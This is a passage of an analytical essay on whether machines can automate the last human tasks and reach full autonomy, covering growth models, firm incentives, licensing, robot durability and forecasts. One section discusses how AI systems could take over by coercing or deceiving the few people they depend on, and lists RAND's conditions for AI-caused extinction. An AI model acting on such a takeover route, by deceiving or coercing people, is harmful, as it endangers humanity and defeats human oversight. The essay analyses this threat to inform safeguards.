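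When σ is above 1/η, automation can stop short of 100 percent if data is sufficiently more useful for some tasks than for others. Machines concentrate on the tasks they already do well, which gives them more data on those tasks. People keep the other tasks permanently, and their wages rise without limit even though their share of income falls towards zero. In this model, machines eventually take over tasks that are hard to replace, but people may keep some that are easy to replace.

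But a limit gives no date. Farboodi and colleagues also show that when σ is below 1/η, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. Suppose that the economy is already following this pattern after 50 years, with people doing 10 percent of tasks. The time at which they would do only 1 percent depends enormously on η:

| η | Years from the start until people do 1% of tasks |
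|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 500 |
| 0.8 | about 89 |

The paper's simulations use 0.2. In one of them, automation rises quickly to about 95 percent and then slows down. This slowdown also depends on keeping the number of machines fixed. If people invest part of their income in more machines, growth explodes in finite time, even when tasks are strongly complementary.

This long tail would be fairly harmless. Machines can do the remaining tasks, but people do them more cheaply. If everyone stopped working, machines would take over at a higher cost, so output would fall but not to zero. This is close to the claim in step 3, even though the tasks are complements.

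This result follows from assuming that machines can already do every task, at least badly. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that current AI systems can't do some tasks at all, however much computing power they have, and that companies hire lawyers and doctors to produce training data for such work. They expect this "cold start" problem to be temporary. They model it by subtracting a constant from a machine's productivity, so that the machine is useless until it has enough data to offset the constant. With η at 0.2, a constant ten times as large requires 100,000 times as much data. A high wage might not do much to speed up the automation of such a task.

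Firms in the model do the work that pays today, without deliberately targeting bottlenecks, and ignore what the data from that work will later be worth to others. When tasks are complements, the market's incentive works in the right direction but is too weak, and a planner who counted that later value would initially put more machines on the tasks with little data.

The result changes when data from one task can help automate others. If every task can benefit from every other task's data through some chain of related tasks, automation approaches 100 percent whatever σ is, so even easily replaced tasks are eventually automated. But progress can be very uneven. A core of closely related industries may automate quickly because their data is most useful to one another, while the rest of the economy automates later.

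### Buying automation with computing power

In *GATE*, by contrast, automation comes from deliberate investment. A hypothetical planner aims to maximize people's consumption over time. The planner divides output between consumption, computing hardware, research on chips and software, and other capital, and divides computing power between training AI systems and running them. When tasks still done by people hold back output, a larger training run becomes a better investment because it lets machines take over more of those tasks.

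However, the planner can't direct spending at a particular bottleneck. Machines take over tasks from the simplest to the most complex, and spending can change when they reach a task but not the order. If the most valuable task is also the most complex, machines have to be able to do all the others first.

The model also assumes that a finite amount of computing power is enough to automate every task. Up to that point, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same number of additional tasks. If machines do 20 percent of tasks at first and could do all of them after a 10,000-fold increase, each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points. Going from 99 to 100 percent then takes a training run only 12 percent larger.

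In *GATE*, the last tasks take a long time to automate only if users choose settings that make computing power grow slowly near the end, while in *Data-Driven Automation* they can take hundreds of thousands of years. Much of the difference comes from what each model treats as scarce. *GATE* leaves out data, which could make its timelines too optimistic, according to its documentation. *Data-Driven Automation* assumes that data is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

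Even in *GATE*, a high reward can speed up automation only so much. Expanding computing power quickly costs much more than expanding it slowly, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. An optional setting reduces the return on research, since a company that makes a discovery may capture only part of its value. Another leaves the planner unsure whether automation will reach 100 percent or level off first, which can reduce or delay investment. A widespread belief that the last tasks can't be automated could therefore help keep humans doing them.

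### What a firm would save

Suppose a parcel company once needed 1,000 people to sort parcels. Machines now do 99 percent of that work, and ten people clear jams for $60,000 a year each. A robot that could clear jams would cost $200 million to develop, or $20 million a year in interest at 10 percent. Each robot would do one person's work and cost $20,000 a year to run. Replacing the ten people would save $400,000 a year, far less than the $20 million in interest, so the company keeps them.

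Now suppose that the company's output grows a hundredfold. Whether the robot becomes worthwhile depends on what the extra work is like:

| After output grows a hundredfold | Yearly gain from automating | Yearly development cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people clear the same kind of jam | $40 million | $20 million |
| Ten people do each of 100 different tasks, and each task needs its own robot | $0.4 million per task | $20 million per task |
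| The company has work for 1,000 people but can find only 100 | $436 million | $20 million |

If the task stays the same, the robot pays for itself once it can replace more than 500 people. If the leftover work is split into many small tasks, growth alone doesn't help, and pay would have to rise above $2 million a year to make a separate robot for each task worthwhile. The last row assumes that each filled job brings in $500,000 a year after other costs. Most of the gain in that row comes from parcels the company couldn't otherwise sort, not from saved wages.

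Growth helps in the first case because the company pays for development only once. If each robot cost $70,000 a year to run, the company would keep hiring people at $60,000 no matter how large it became.

Lee's view that firms will hire people for the last 1 percent and expand the whole operation fits the case of many small tasks. He and Cotra disagree about whether the reward would be larger in chip factories. Lee asks whether the factories would run dramatically faster without people. If not, automation would only save the salaries of a few thousand workers, a useful but not enormous gain. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so the real gain would come from building and staffing more factories.

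Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects they lack the unwritten knowledge of Taiwanese experts. If he is right, the reward is large but the task is harder to automate. Cotra expects AI companies to train systems on that knowledge because it is valuable.

Their interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that making chips also depends on thousands of components whose production may be less profitable to automate. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. Suppose one costs $2 billion to develop, ten times as much as the jam-clearing robot, and the same $20,000 a year to run. It would pay for itself once it had replaced 5,000 people, even if they were spread over 500 tasks, none of which could justify its own robot. Machines might then take over cheap tasks at about the same time as valuable ones.

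### A century of the same incentive

Clancy doubts that the incentive to automate bottlenecks will speed up growth, because that incentive is not new. American wages have risen for more than a century, which makes replacing a worker more rewarding. Studies find that research responds to such opportunities, and the United States spends far more on research than it used to. Yet growth has stayed at around 2 percent a year. Clancy concludes that Besiroglu's model is missing something important.

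The incentive may still have had an effect. If the remaining tasks kept getting harder to automate, more research may have been necessary just to keep growth steady. Jones and Tonetti's estimate that most productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared without further automation is consistent with this. But the history also suggests that the reward can rise for a very long time while the pace stays steady.

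Scholl and Hanson's data also show little sign that high pay determined which jobs were automated. This is weak evidence, since a job may be well paid because it is hard to automate.

Besiroglu answers that the means of automation have changed. Engineers used to design a machine for one small part of production, and firms often had to reorganise everything around it. That took human ingenuity, which grows slowly. Computing power, which investors can expand much faster, can substitute for some of that ingenuity. He expects computing power to grow from enough to automate the first 20 percent of tasks to enough to automate 90 percent within a few decades.

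In support, he said in 2023 that the computing power used to train AI systems had doubled every six months for a decade, a roughly 100-million-fold increase. The two figures don't match, because doubling every six months for ten years gives about a million-fold increase. Either rate is much faster than any workforce has grown. Clancy noted that this expansion had not yet raised economic growth, although AI systems were then doing only a small part of the economy's work.

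Besiroglu's answer is strongest for tasks that mainly require more computing power and weaker for those that machines have to learn through real-world experience. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, need real failures to learn from, which takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. A company can't always get that experience sooner by paying more.

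A rich economy can sometimes speed up testing, though. Besiroglu suggests it could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of testing one a year. That would be wasteful by today's standards, but worth the money if testing were holding everything else back. It could also design experiments better and replace some of them with simulations. Clancy considers these possibilities speculative, and they seem more promising for rockets than for a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear.

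### Tasks that the law reserves for people

Licensing rules may keep people doing some tasks even when a machine can do them cheaply. Clancy lists medicine, law, accounting, engineering, architecture, plumbing and cosmetology among the services that require a licence. *GATE* leaves out such restrictions, though its documentation mentions rules protecting lawyers and judges as a possible addition.

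Liability can have a similar effect without a ban. If the parcel company had to pay $50,000 a year to insure each robot against accidents, the yearly cost of a robot would rise from $20,000 to $70,000. People would then be cheaper at $60,000, however many jams there were to clear. Wages could eventually rise above $70,000 and make robots cheaper again, whereas a ban would rule robots out at any wage.

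Restrictions can still change, and Besiroglu argues that the potential gains from AI would give people an unusually strong reason to repeal them or get round them. He also expects restrictions on AI development to become harder to enforce, because the cost of training a given model was falling by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, it would fall about 10,000-fold in a decade. Even if restrictions on development fail, a court can still refuse to accept a machine as a judge.

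Besiroglu concedes that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear energy and human genetic modification, and he doesn't claim to know whether it would slow AI. Clancy replies that some of these arguments assume AI will already be powerful enough to change politics, which it may not be if other bottlenecks hold it back. Reform also takes time in a democracy. Licence holders have a reason to resist it, and they have more to lose when the price of their work is higher.

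A protected task could be automated abruptly, because machines might have been able to do it for decades before a legislature changed the rule. The date of automation would then be weak evidence of how hard the task was to automate.

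## What full machine autonomy requires

Some rules that keep people in their jobs would affect whether machines could keep running if everyone died. If only people may operate power stations, nobody will have built robots to replace the operators, and the data centres could lose power within days. A rule that only people may conduct weddings would not stop the machines from running.

Cotra's test for full machine autonomy is whether AI systems could keep multiplying if everyone died. These systems include the chips, factories, power plants and robots as well as the programs, and together they would have to keep growing until they reached hard physical limits.

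The machines could begin multiplying through software improvements, since a more efficient model lets more copies run on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need the whole chain of production, from quartz mines to new data centres. To continue for centuries, they would also need science that people haven't done yet. They would have to find new materials and sources of energy when the old ones ran short, cope with pollution from their own factories, and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

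Continued growth is a stricter condition than independence, because AI systems that replaced their own worn-out parts would not need people even if they never grew in number.

All this work takes hands of some kind. Lee doubts that robots are close to having them, because a human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, while a robot may need repair after a few days. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks control is the real obstacle. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. These examples show that crude hands can do skilled work under good control. They don't resolve Lee's point about durability, because a technician can service the manipulator and the amputee's body repairs itself.

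### Ability and deployment

Autonomy depends on what people have built as well as on what AI systems could do, as the power grid example showed. Cotra allows that AI systems without the robots they needed might find a creative way to manage.

Cotra wants her test to include deployment because she expects it to follow soon after AI systems become capable enough. AI companies would race to automate their own production, and could take over suppliers that moved too slowly. Earlier AI systems would already be doing much of the work, so companies could adopt the newest ones quickly. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

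The simulation in Part 2 of *The AI industrial explosion* suggests that the physical build-out could take somewhat longer. It starts from today's American economy and assumes that machines can suddenly do all the work. The number of robots rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, and energy production takes roughly four years to double. Most of the country's fixed assets, worth about $50 trillion in total, are things like houses, shops and hospitals, which are of little use for making machines. An economy that had already built many automated factories would get there sooner. Autonomy might also need a smaller build-out, since the machines only have to cover every necessary site, not double the energy supply.

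### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the approach to autonomy into three thresholds. She applies the removal test to one sector at a time:

- At adequacy, machines alone can produce something, however little.
- At parity, losing the AI systems reduces output more than losing the people does.
- At supremacy, removing the people raises output.

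The table gives invented figures for a sector that produces 100 units a month when people and AI systems work together.

| Stage | Output without the people | Output without the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Just past adequacy | 1 | 50 |
| Just past parity | 31 | 30 |
| Within Cotra's 25 percent threshold | 80 | 10 |
| Supremacy | 102 | 5 |

If the sector is AI research, machines just past adequacy would need a century alone to make the progress that people and machines together make in a year. Just past parity, they would need a little over three years. People would still be very useful at that point, because removing them would reduce output by 69 percent, compared with 70 percent for removing the AI systems.

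A sector can't reach parity before adequacy. Until machines can produce something alone, removing the people reduces output by 100 percent, and removing the AI systems can't reduce it by more than that.

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. A person who teams up with a computer can still draw against another computer, but only by deferring to the machine on every move. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use the computer alone.

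She thinks AI research has probably not reached adequacy. If giant teams of AI agents replaced all the researchers, she expects they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. Nobody is likely to find out when agents first become able to advance the field on their own, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

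Cotra uses "AI production" to mean everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chip factories, the firms that equip them and power plants. Adequacy is harder to reach here because the steps are strong complements. If robots can do everything except replace one essential part in a lithography machine, chip production without people eventually stops.

Cotra expects research to pass the thresholds first and then help production pass them. AI systems developed through automated research could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so the remaining work would mainly be building robots and deploying them widely. This is plausible if a lack of skill holds robots back, but less so if Lee is right about the cost and durability of their bodies.

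Adequacy in AI production falls short of autonomy. Suppose machines working alone can make three new chips a year for every 100 in use, while ten of those 100 fail. The sector has passed adequacy, but its stock of chips shrinks by 7 percent a year and halves in under ten years. To sustain themselves, machines have to make chips, robots and power equipment at least as fast as existing stocks wear out. They don't have to reach supremacy, which Cotra places well past bare self-sufficiency. At supremacy, she argues, people would be worse than useless at almost any physical task whose success an outside observer could judge.

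When parity is reached depends on which machines the comparison removes. Chipmakers who lost only their AI systems could still make chips with their ordinary equipment, but without any machines they could make none, because nobody can etch a modern chip by hand. Under this stricter comparison, chipmaking would pass parity as soon as it passed adequacy.

### How much of the economy machines would need

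Karnofsky's worry about the last 1 percent of research covers delays as well as missing skills. AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for a regulator. Even systems that could do everything people do might have to wait for the results. He also suspects that some experts who predicted when machines would be able to do every task were picturing slightly less capable machines.

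His answer is the narrow loop of computers, solar panels, robots and space probes. He admits that he hasn't shown in detail how AI systems would automate each activity in it. The loop is also meant to produce explosive growth, which it could do even if humans still performed a few of its tasks, but autonomy requires that machines be able to take over all of those tasks in time.

Collier objects that making chips depends on thousands of components, and her objection extends beyond which ones are profitable to automate. Someone has to mine the ores and organise the transport, and she finds it very hard to separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy.

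Input-output tables offer a partial test. The method in *AI industrial takeoff* (2026) is to find the fastest rate at which an economy with no human workers could reproduce itself. Leaving out consumption and trade, its condition is roughly

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment that lets everything grow at rate g. The machines can maintain themselves if g is zero and multiply if it is above zero. Suppose there were only one industry, and it needed 80 cents' worth of equipment for each dollar of yearly output. If 50 cents of that dollar went to materials and 10 cents to replacing worn-out equipment, the remaining 40 cents could enlarge the equipment by 50 percent a year.

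When the calculation covers 398 American industries and allows for poorer ores and construction delays, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years, assuming factories run at the pace they could sustain in an emergency. Construction and heavy industry dominate, as in the earlier input-output analysis.

But mathematically, each of the 398 industries must still produce something, because each supplies something that the others use, directly or through a chain of purchases. A few industries produce most of the loop's output, but the loop still needs a wide variety of inputs.

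The tables overstate this variety in some places and understate it in others. The simulated data centres still buy advertising, for example, which they would hardly need if all their customers were dead. But an industry such as chemicals appears as only one or a few entries, though a chip factory may need a particular chemical from a single plant. In a discussion of the analysis, a commenter argued that chip production might be the main obstacle to fast growth because it is very complex and slow to expand. The reply was that chips are too small a share of the necessary equipment to be the main obstacle, though a larger sector might contain a hidden bottleneck. Chips' small share is weak reassurance, for the same reason that farming's small share of GDP is.

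These calculations also assume that machines can replace the workers in every industry, so they can't show that this is possible. They support Karnofsky's claim that machines could multiply without most of what people now produce. Collier still seems right that the number of different tasks would be large.

Distance would cut off an industry on the Moon from the rest of the economy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has summarised a plan to build one in six generations of equipment. The first makes gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells, and only the sixth makes all its electronics locally. Until then, the lunar factories would depend on deliveries from Earth, however much metal they produced.

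The list of necessary tasks could also change. Cotra thinks AI systems might develop tiny semi-biological machines that copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Those machines would need no quartz mines or chip factories, so a task that only people could do in a chip factory would no longer matter. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would probably find a solution, but suspects that it would take a new kind of technology.

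### Cheap tasks that machines can't do without

Fast growth can begin while machines still depend completely on people. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could help with the one that remained. The earlier formula gives the same ceiling when σ is 0. Hanson similarly argues in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, that substitutes for "almost all" human factory workers would let the economy grow much faster. Autonomy, however, requires substitutes for everyone whose work the machines need.

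Suppose a largely automated economy produces $10 trillion a year and still employs 1,000 people, at $100,000 each, to repair the lithography machines used to make chips. Their pay is 0.001 percent of output. If no machine can do or learn their work, and no other technology can replace the chips, the AI systems will eventually stop running without these workers.

If machines relied on 1,000 people to repair their chips, they might still run for a long time without those people. If 10 percent of chips failed each year, half would still work after about six and a half years, and 1 percent after about 44. The machines would have that long to learn the repairs. If the 1,000 people kept the power grid stable instead, the machines might have only hours. A leftover task therefore prevents autonomy only if machines can't learn it or find a way around it before their supplies run out.

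To suggest how long that might take, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. If AI systems took 30 years and had no spare chips, only about 4 percent of their original chips would still be working. Cotra expects AI systems to do better, partly because she thinks they will be very good at learning by trial and error.

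For full machine autonomy, step 3 is false as a general claim. The last human tasks can cost almost nothing and employ almost nobody, yet still determine whether machines could survive without people. Step 3 is true of tasks outside the loop, such as cutting hair, however much people value them. A task inside the loop stays important unless machines learn to do it or a new technology removes the need for it. Step 3 would hold for every human task in AI production once that sector reached supremacy, but by then there would be no last fraction of tasks left to dismiss.

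### How many people an AI takeover would need

Cotra's point is that AI systems would endanger themselves by killing everyone while they depend on people. A report on human extinction by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, makes a similar point. According to The Sociable, the report lists four things an AI system would need to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, access to key physical systems, the ability to operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people.

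This protection weakens as the number of people the machines need falls below Cotra's guess of tens of millions. Tens of millions of workers would be spread across many countries and employers, and an AI system could hardly coerce them all in secret. But a thousand people could live on one guarded site. If one person in a million were willing to help an AI system take over, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, enough to fill 1,000 jobs but not 10,000.

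They would also need the right skills, or an AI system that could supply them through an earpiece. Lee thinks a society run this way could exist long before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He says a thousand people would not be enough, and guesses that it would take tens of millions because the leftover work is so scattered.

Lee also points out that needing only a very small number of people would be a poor barrier to full autonomy. If the machines needed only 1,000 human bodies, they could use robots that broke down every week and constantly repair or replace those robots. This would be far less practical with tens of millions of bodies to replace. The last thousand people might therefore be easier to replace than the millions before them, unless they were last because their work was unusually hard.

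Nobody seems to have a good count of the people AI systems still depend on. Cotra would like someone to map all of AI production, find out how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and track that number over time. Anyone making this count would have to specify how many AI systems the remaining people sustain, since fewer systems would presumably need fewer people.

AI systems that depended on many people might still take over by controlling those people. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for autonomy before adding safeguards. AI systems could also reach autonomy by deceiving or forcing people into building the necessary factories.

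The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar argument against RAND. RAND researcher Michael Vermeer had written a Scientific American essay, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, with a subtitle saying that "it wouldn’t be that easy". The group's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

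A commenter objected that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its report to extinction. The example also involves an invader whose soldiers were already in the country, so it is little evidence of how an AI system without bodies would gain control. But it supports the narrower point that rulers can control people whose work they need.

Dependence also protects only the people the machines need. If 10,000 workers were enough, the AI systems would have a practical reason to keep those workers alive, and perhaps whoever fed them, but not the other eight billion people.

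The number matters even if AI systems never try to take over. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation could make every state like the ones that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Those states still need workers to run the wells, so a government could lose most of its need for its citizens long before machines could do every job.

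## What the argument does to forecasts of full machine autonomy

A forecast of when machines will manage without people depends heavily on which tasks the forecaster has in mind. Cotra says in Planned Obsolescence that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years. In surveys of AI researchers, changing the wording roughly quadruples the expected wait, even though both wordings seem to describe the same event.

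### Every task or every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will outdo people at everything, using two versions of the question. The first is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is about "full automation of labor", the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the date by which the researchers as a group thought each had a 50 percent chance of happening.

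| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The occupation dates for 2022 and 2023 come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The other dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. AI Impacts collected the survey answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026.

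In 2022, researchers expected it to take 37 years before every task could be automated and 142 years before every occupation could be. In the latest survey, the figures were 18 and 74 years. The gap between the two forecasts has shrunk by almost half, but the longer one is still about four times the shorter.

This is odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the occupation date shouldn't be later than the task date.

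Hanson complained about the same inconsistency when he spoke to AI Impacts in 2019. As he remembered an earlier survey, researchers gave dates about twice as far away when asked when most people would lose their jobs. "If computers can do everything cheaper, then they will, right?" he asked. One answer is that firms take time to adopt machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap this way, saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts' definition requires only that people could build the machines, so slow adoption shouldn't count, though some researchers may have counted it anyway.

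Hanson's own explanation is that people who think about something in the abstract tend to trust simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, they feel sure that they will have a happy marriage, but less sure that their present relationship will survive next week. "Every task" sounds abstract, whereas "every occupation" may bring to mind nurses and plumbers and the problems they deal with each day. Hanson trusts answers about particulars more, so he would ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in 20 years and extrapolate from that. He conceded that this works only while the problems, tools and people stay roughly the same. AI research has changed a great deal since 2019.

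Individual respondents may not have been inconsistent, since AI Impacts asked only some of them about high-level machine intelligence. But the 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that answers in earlier rounds were sensitive to seemingly unimportant choices of framing. According to Portfolio, the latest survey's researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may partly explain it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 edition "full of contradictions".

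The 56-year gap therefore suggests that researchers don't have a settled view of what "all" tasks involves. It shouldn't be read as the time machines need to get from most tasks to all of them, because both questions ask about all of them. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions into a single estimate and finds that people have reported the earlier date far more widely. Combining them discourages selective reporting, but averaging two contradictory answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

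The sample is also limited. AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 addresses, about 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. The occupation date also moved 66 years closer in about two years, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

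### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee use the same definition of full machine autonomy, so wording explains less of the gap between their forecasts. In a January 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that autonomy is more likely than not within ten years, by the first quarter of 2036, and might happen within five. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with a less than 10 percent chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never does.

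Even on Lee's numbers, there is at least a 40 percent chance that machines become autonomous between about 2046 and 2076, within the lifetimes of many people now in school.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world have repeatedly taken longer than he expected. Six years before the exchange, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that they needed too much engineering and human maintenance for a low-margin business. He doesn't think the company was waiting for a technical breakthrough.

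The example shows that a working machine can spread slowly. But low margins explain slow automation much better for lunch than for AI chips, as Collier suggested when she asked whether there would be a stronger incentive to automate a chip factory.

#### Hands and brains

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots can handle objects nearly as well as people. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Collier brings up an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which, as she understands it, argues that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a human hand feels, so there would be nothing to train a robot on. She also gives the usual reply that a robot can use different senses from a person's, just as self-driving cars add lidar and radar to their cameras.

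Cotra leans towards thinking that robots' software limits them more than their bodies do. This affects when full autonomy arrives, because better software could run on existing robots. If hands are the problem, someone has to invent better ones and then mass-produce them. Cotra would like to know whether $100 million would be enough to develop a great hand. If so, robots may have poor hands today only because nobody has had enough reason to pay for better ones.

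Lee's own argument doesn't depend much on robots having poor hands. He says that many cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. His doubts about the robots' cost and durability are harder to answer.

#### Durability

A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for 10 to 30 years. Lee gives the example of a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

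Suppose factories make 10 million robots a year and nobody can repair them. If each lasts a week, only about 190,000 are working at any time. If each lasts five years, 50 million are working, and if each lasts 20 years, 200 million are. Durability can therefore make a bigger difference than any plausible increase in production. Repairs would help, but until robots can repair other robots, people will have to do that work, which adds to the remaining human tasks.

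Lee puts 10 to 20 percent on "never", partly because Lee thinks bodies like ours may need a different kind of technology. Aeroplanes are more sophisticated than birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. Steel and plastic might be similarly limited as materials for fingers that heal.

The comparison can also support Cotra. Aeroplanes carry people across oceans without landing on branches, and machines might likewise maintain themselves without doing everything a hand can do. The semi-biological machines Cotra has in mind would avoid the problem altogether, though Lee thinks they could take decades to develop. Counting robots cannot settle their disagreement about how quickly systems far more intelligent than people could discover new technology.

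#### Knowledge inside the chip factories

Lee expects that chipmakers have already automated most of the routine work in their factories. People are still there because machines sometimes break, and fixing them takes someone with rare, specific knowledge who is willing to work the night shift. If he is right, most of the remaining work is hard to automate, and past automation in these factories is a poor guide to how fast the rest will go.

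Cotra expects AI systems to be able to learn such work by trial and error by about 2036. That seems most plausible where a bad first attempt does little damage, and would be less reassuring if the attempt could wreck a machine that nobody knew how to replace.

#### General-purpose robots or people for the last 1 percent

Cotra expects the automation of physical work to follow the same pattern as that of mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with methods that were useful for little else. Then AI systems became able to code, hold conversations, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because developers trained one kind of system on a very broad range of material. Factory robots are like the early programs. Self-driving cars are more general but can still only drive. She thinks mining, construction and repair will need even more general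 robots, and that people are already starting to train them.

Because Lee expects firms to keep combining specialised robots with a few people, he treats humanoid robots as an early warning sign of full automation. If robotics advances quickly while factories make few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people remain essential. If humanoids start replacing a growing share of workers, he could imagine that share reaching 100 percent after a decade or so. Cotra would count progress by any kind of robot, as long as machines were taking over more of the work behind AI.

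Lee also gives one of the few direct estimates of how much the last tasks add to a forecast. He expects that AI could run a society, by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. So at least ten of his fifty years would come after machines could replace human judgement but before they could replace human bodies.

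### What the newest figures show

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee replied that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it has started, but that repairs are a separate problem.

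Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If production then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2040, ignoring robots that wore out. Those 12 to 15 years are well within Lee's range. The two of them may therefore disagree less about how long the expansion takes than about whether today's robots are good enough for it to have begun.

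Humanoid production has been doubling every six months. At that pace there would be about 75 million humanoids by 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider this extrapolation much more speculative than those for other robots. The starting numbers are tiny, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

In one scenario, meant to show what might slow production down, robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Robots also need high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Current world output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used them.

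Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible if the supply of reducers expands aggressively, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck. They assume that people manage the expansion and that robots don't yet help to build robots, so very capable AI systems might expand production faster.

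Better hands would make these numbers harder to reach. Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if much of the industry copied that design, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Lee's cheap robots with poor hands might therefore arrive in large numbers well before robots with good ones.

The evidence on cost is better for four-legged robots. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, and an entry-level model now costs about $1,600. That suggests robot hardware can get cheap quickly once there is a market for it, although a robot that patrols a warehouse doesn't need fingers, so the same may not hold for robots that do. Denain and Rivière count robots but not breakdowns, so their figures can't settle the argument about durability. Cotra and Lee don't give a figure for how much of a chip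 factory's work machines already do. Cotra wants someone to find out how much of TSMC's physical work is automated now, because if her forecast is right, she expects robots to take over more of it in the next few years.

There are more figures for the part of AI production that needs no physical labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that the leading companies are close to handing over the execution of their research to AI, including tasks such as writing code and filtering training data. Anthropic estimates that AI at least "collaborates" in more than 90 percent of its research and development. It also says that, as of November 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company merges. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent work for every workday of human labour.

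A higher threshold gives a much lower figure. Anthropic put the share of work that Claude "leads", one level up on the same scale, at 26 percent in August. Neither percentage shows what would happen if the researchers stopped working, which is the test for Cotra's milestones.

Planned Obsolescence guesses that, within the next couple of years, AI systems will be able to make at least some progress in AI research without people. It expects that about two years later they will matter more to that research than people do, and that within another year people will be a hindrance. That would be around 2031, which leaves about five years for the physical work if machines are to become autonomous by 2036.

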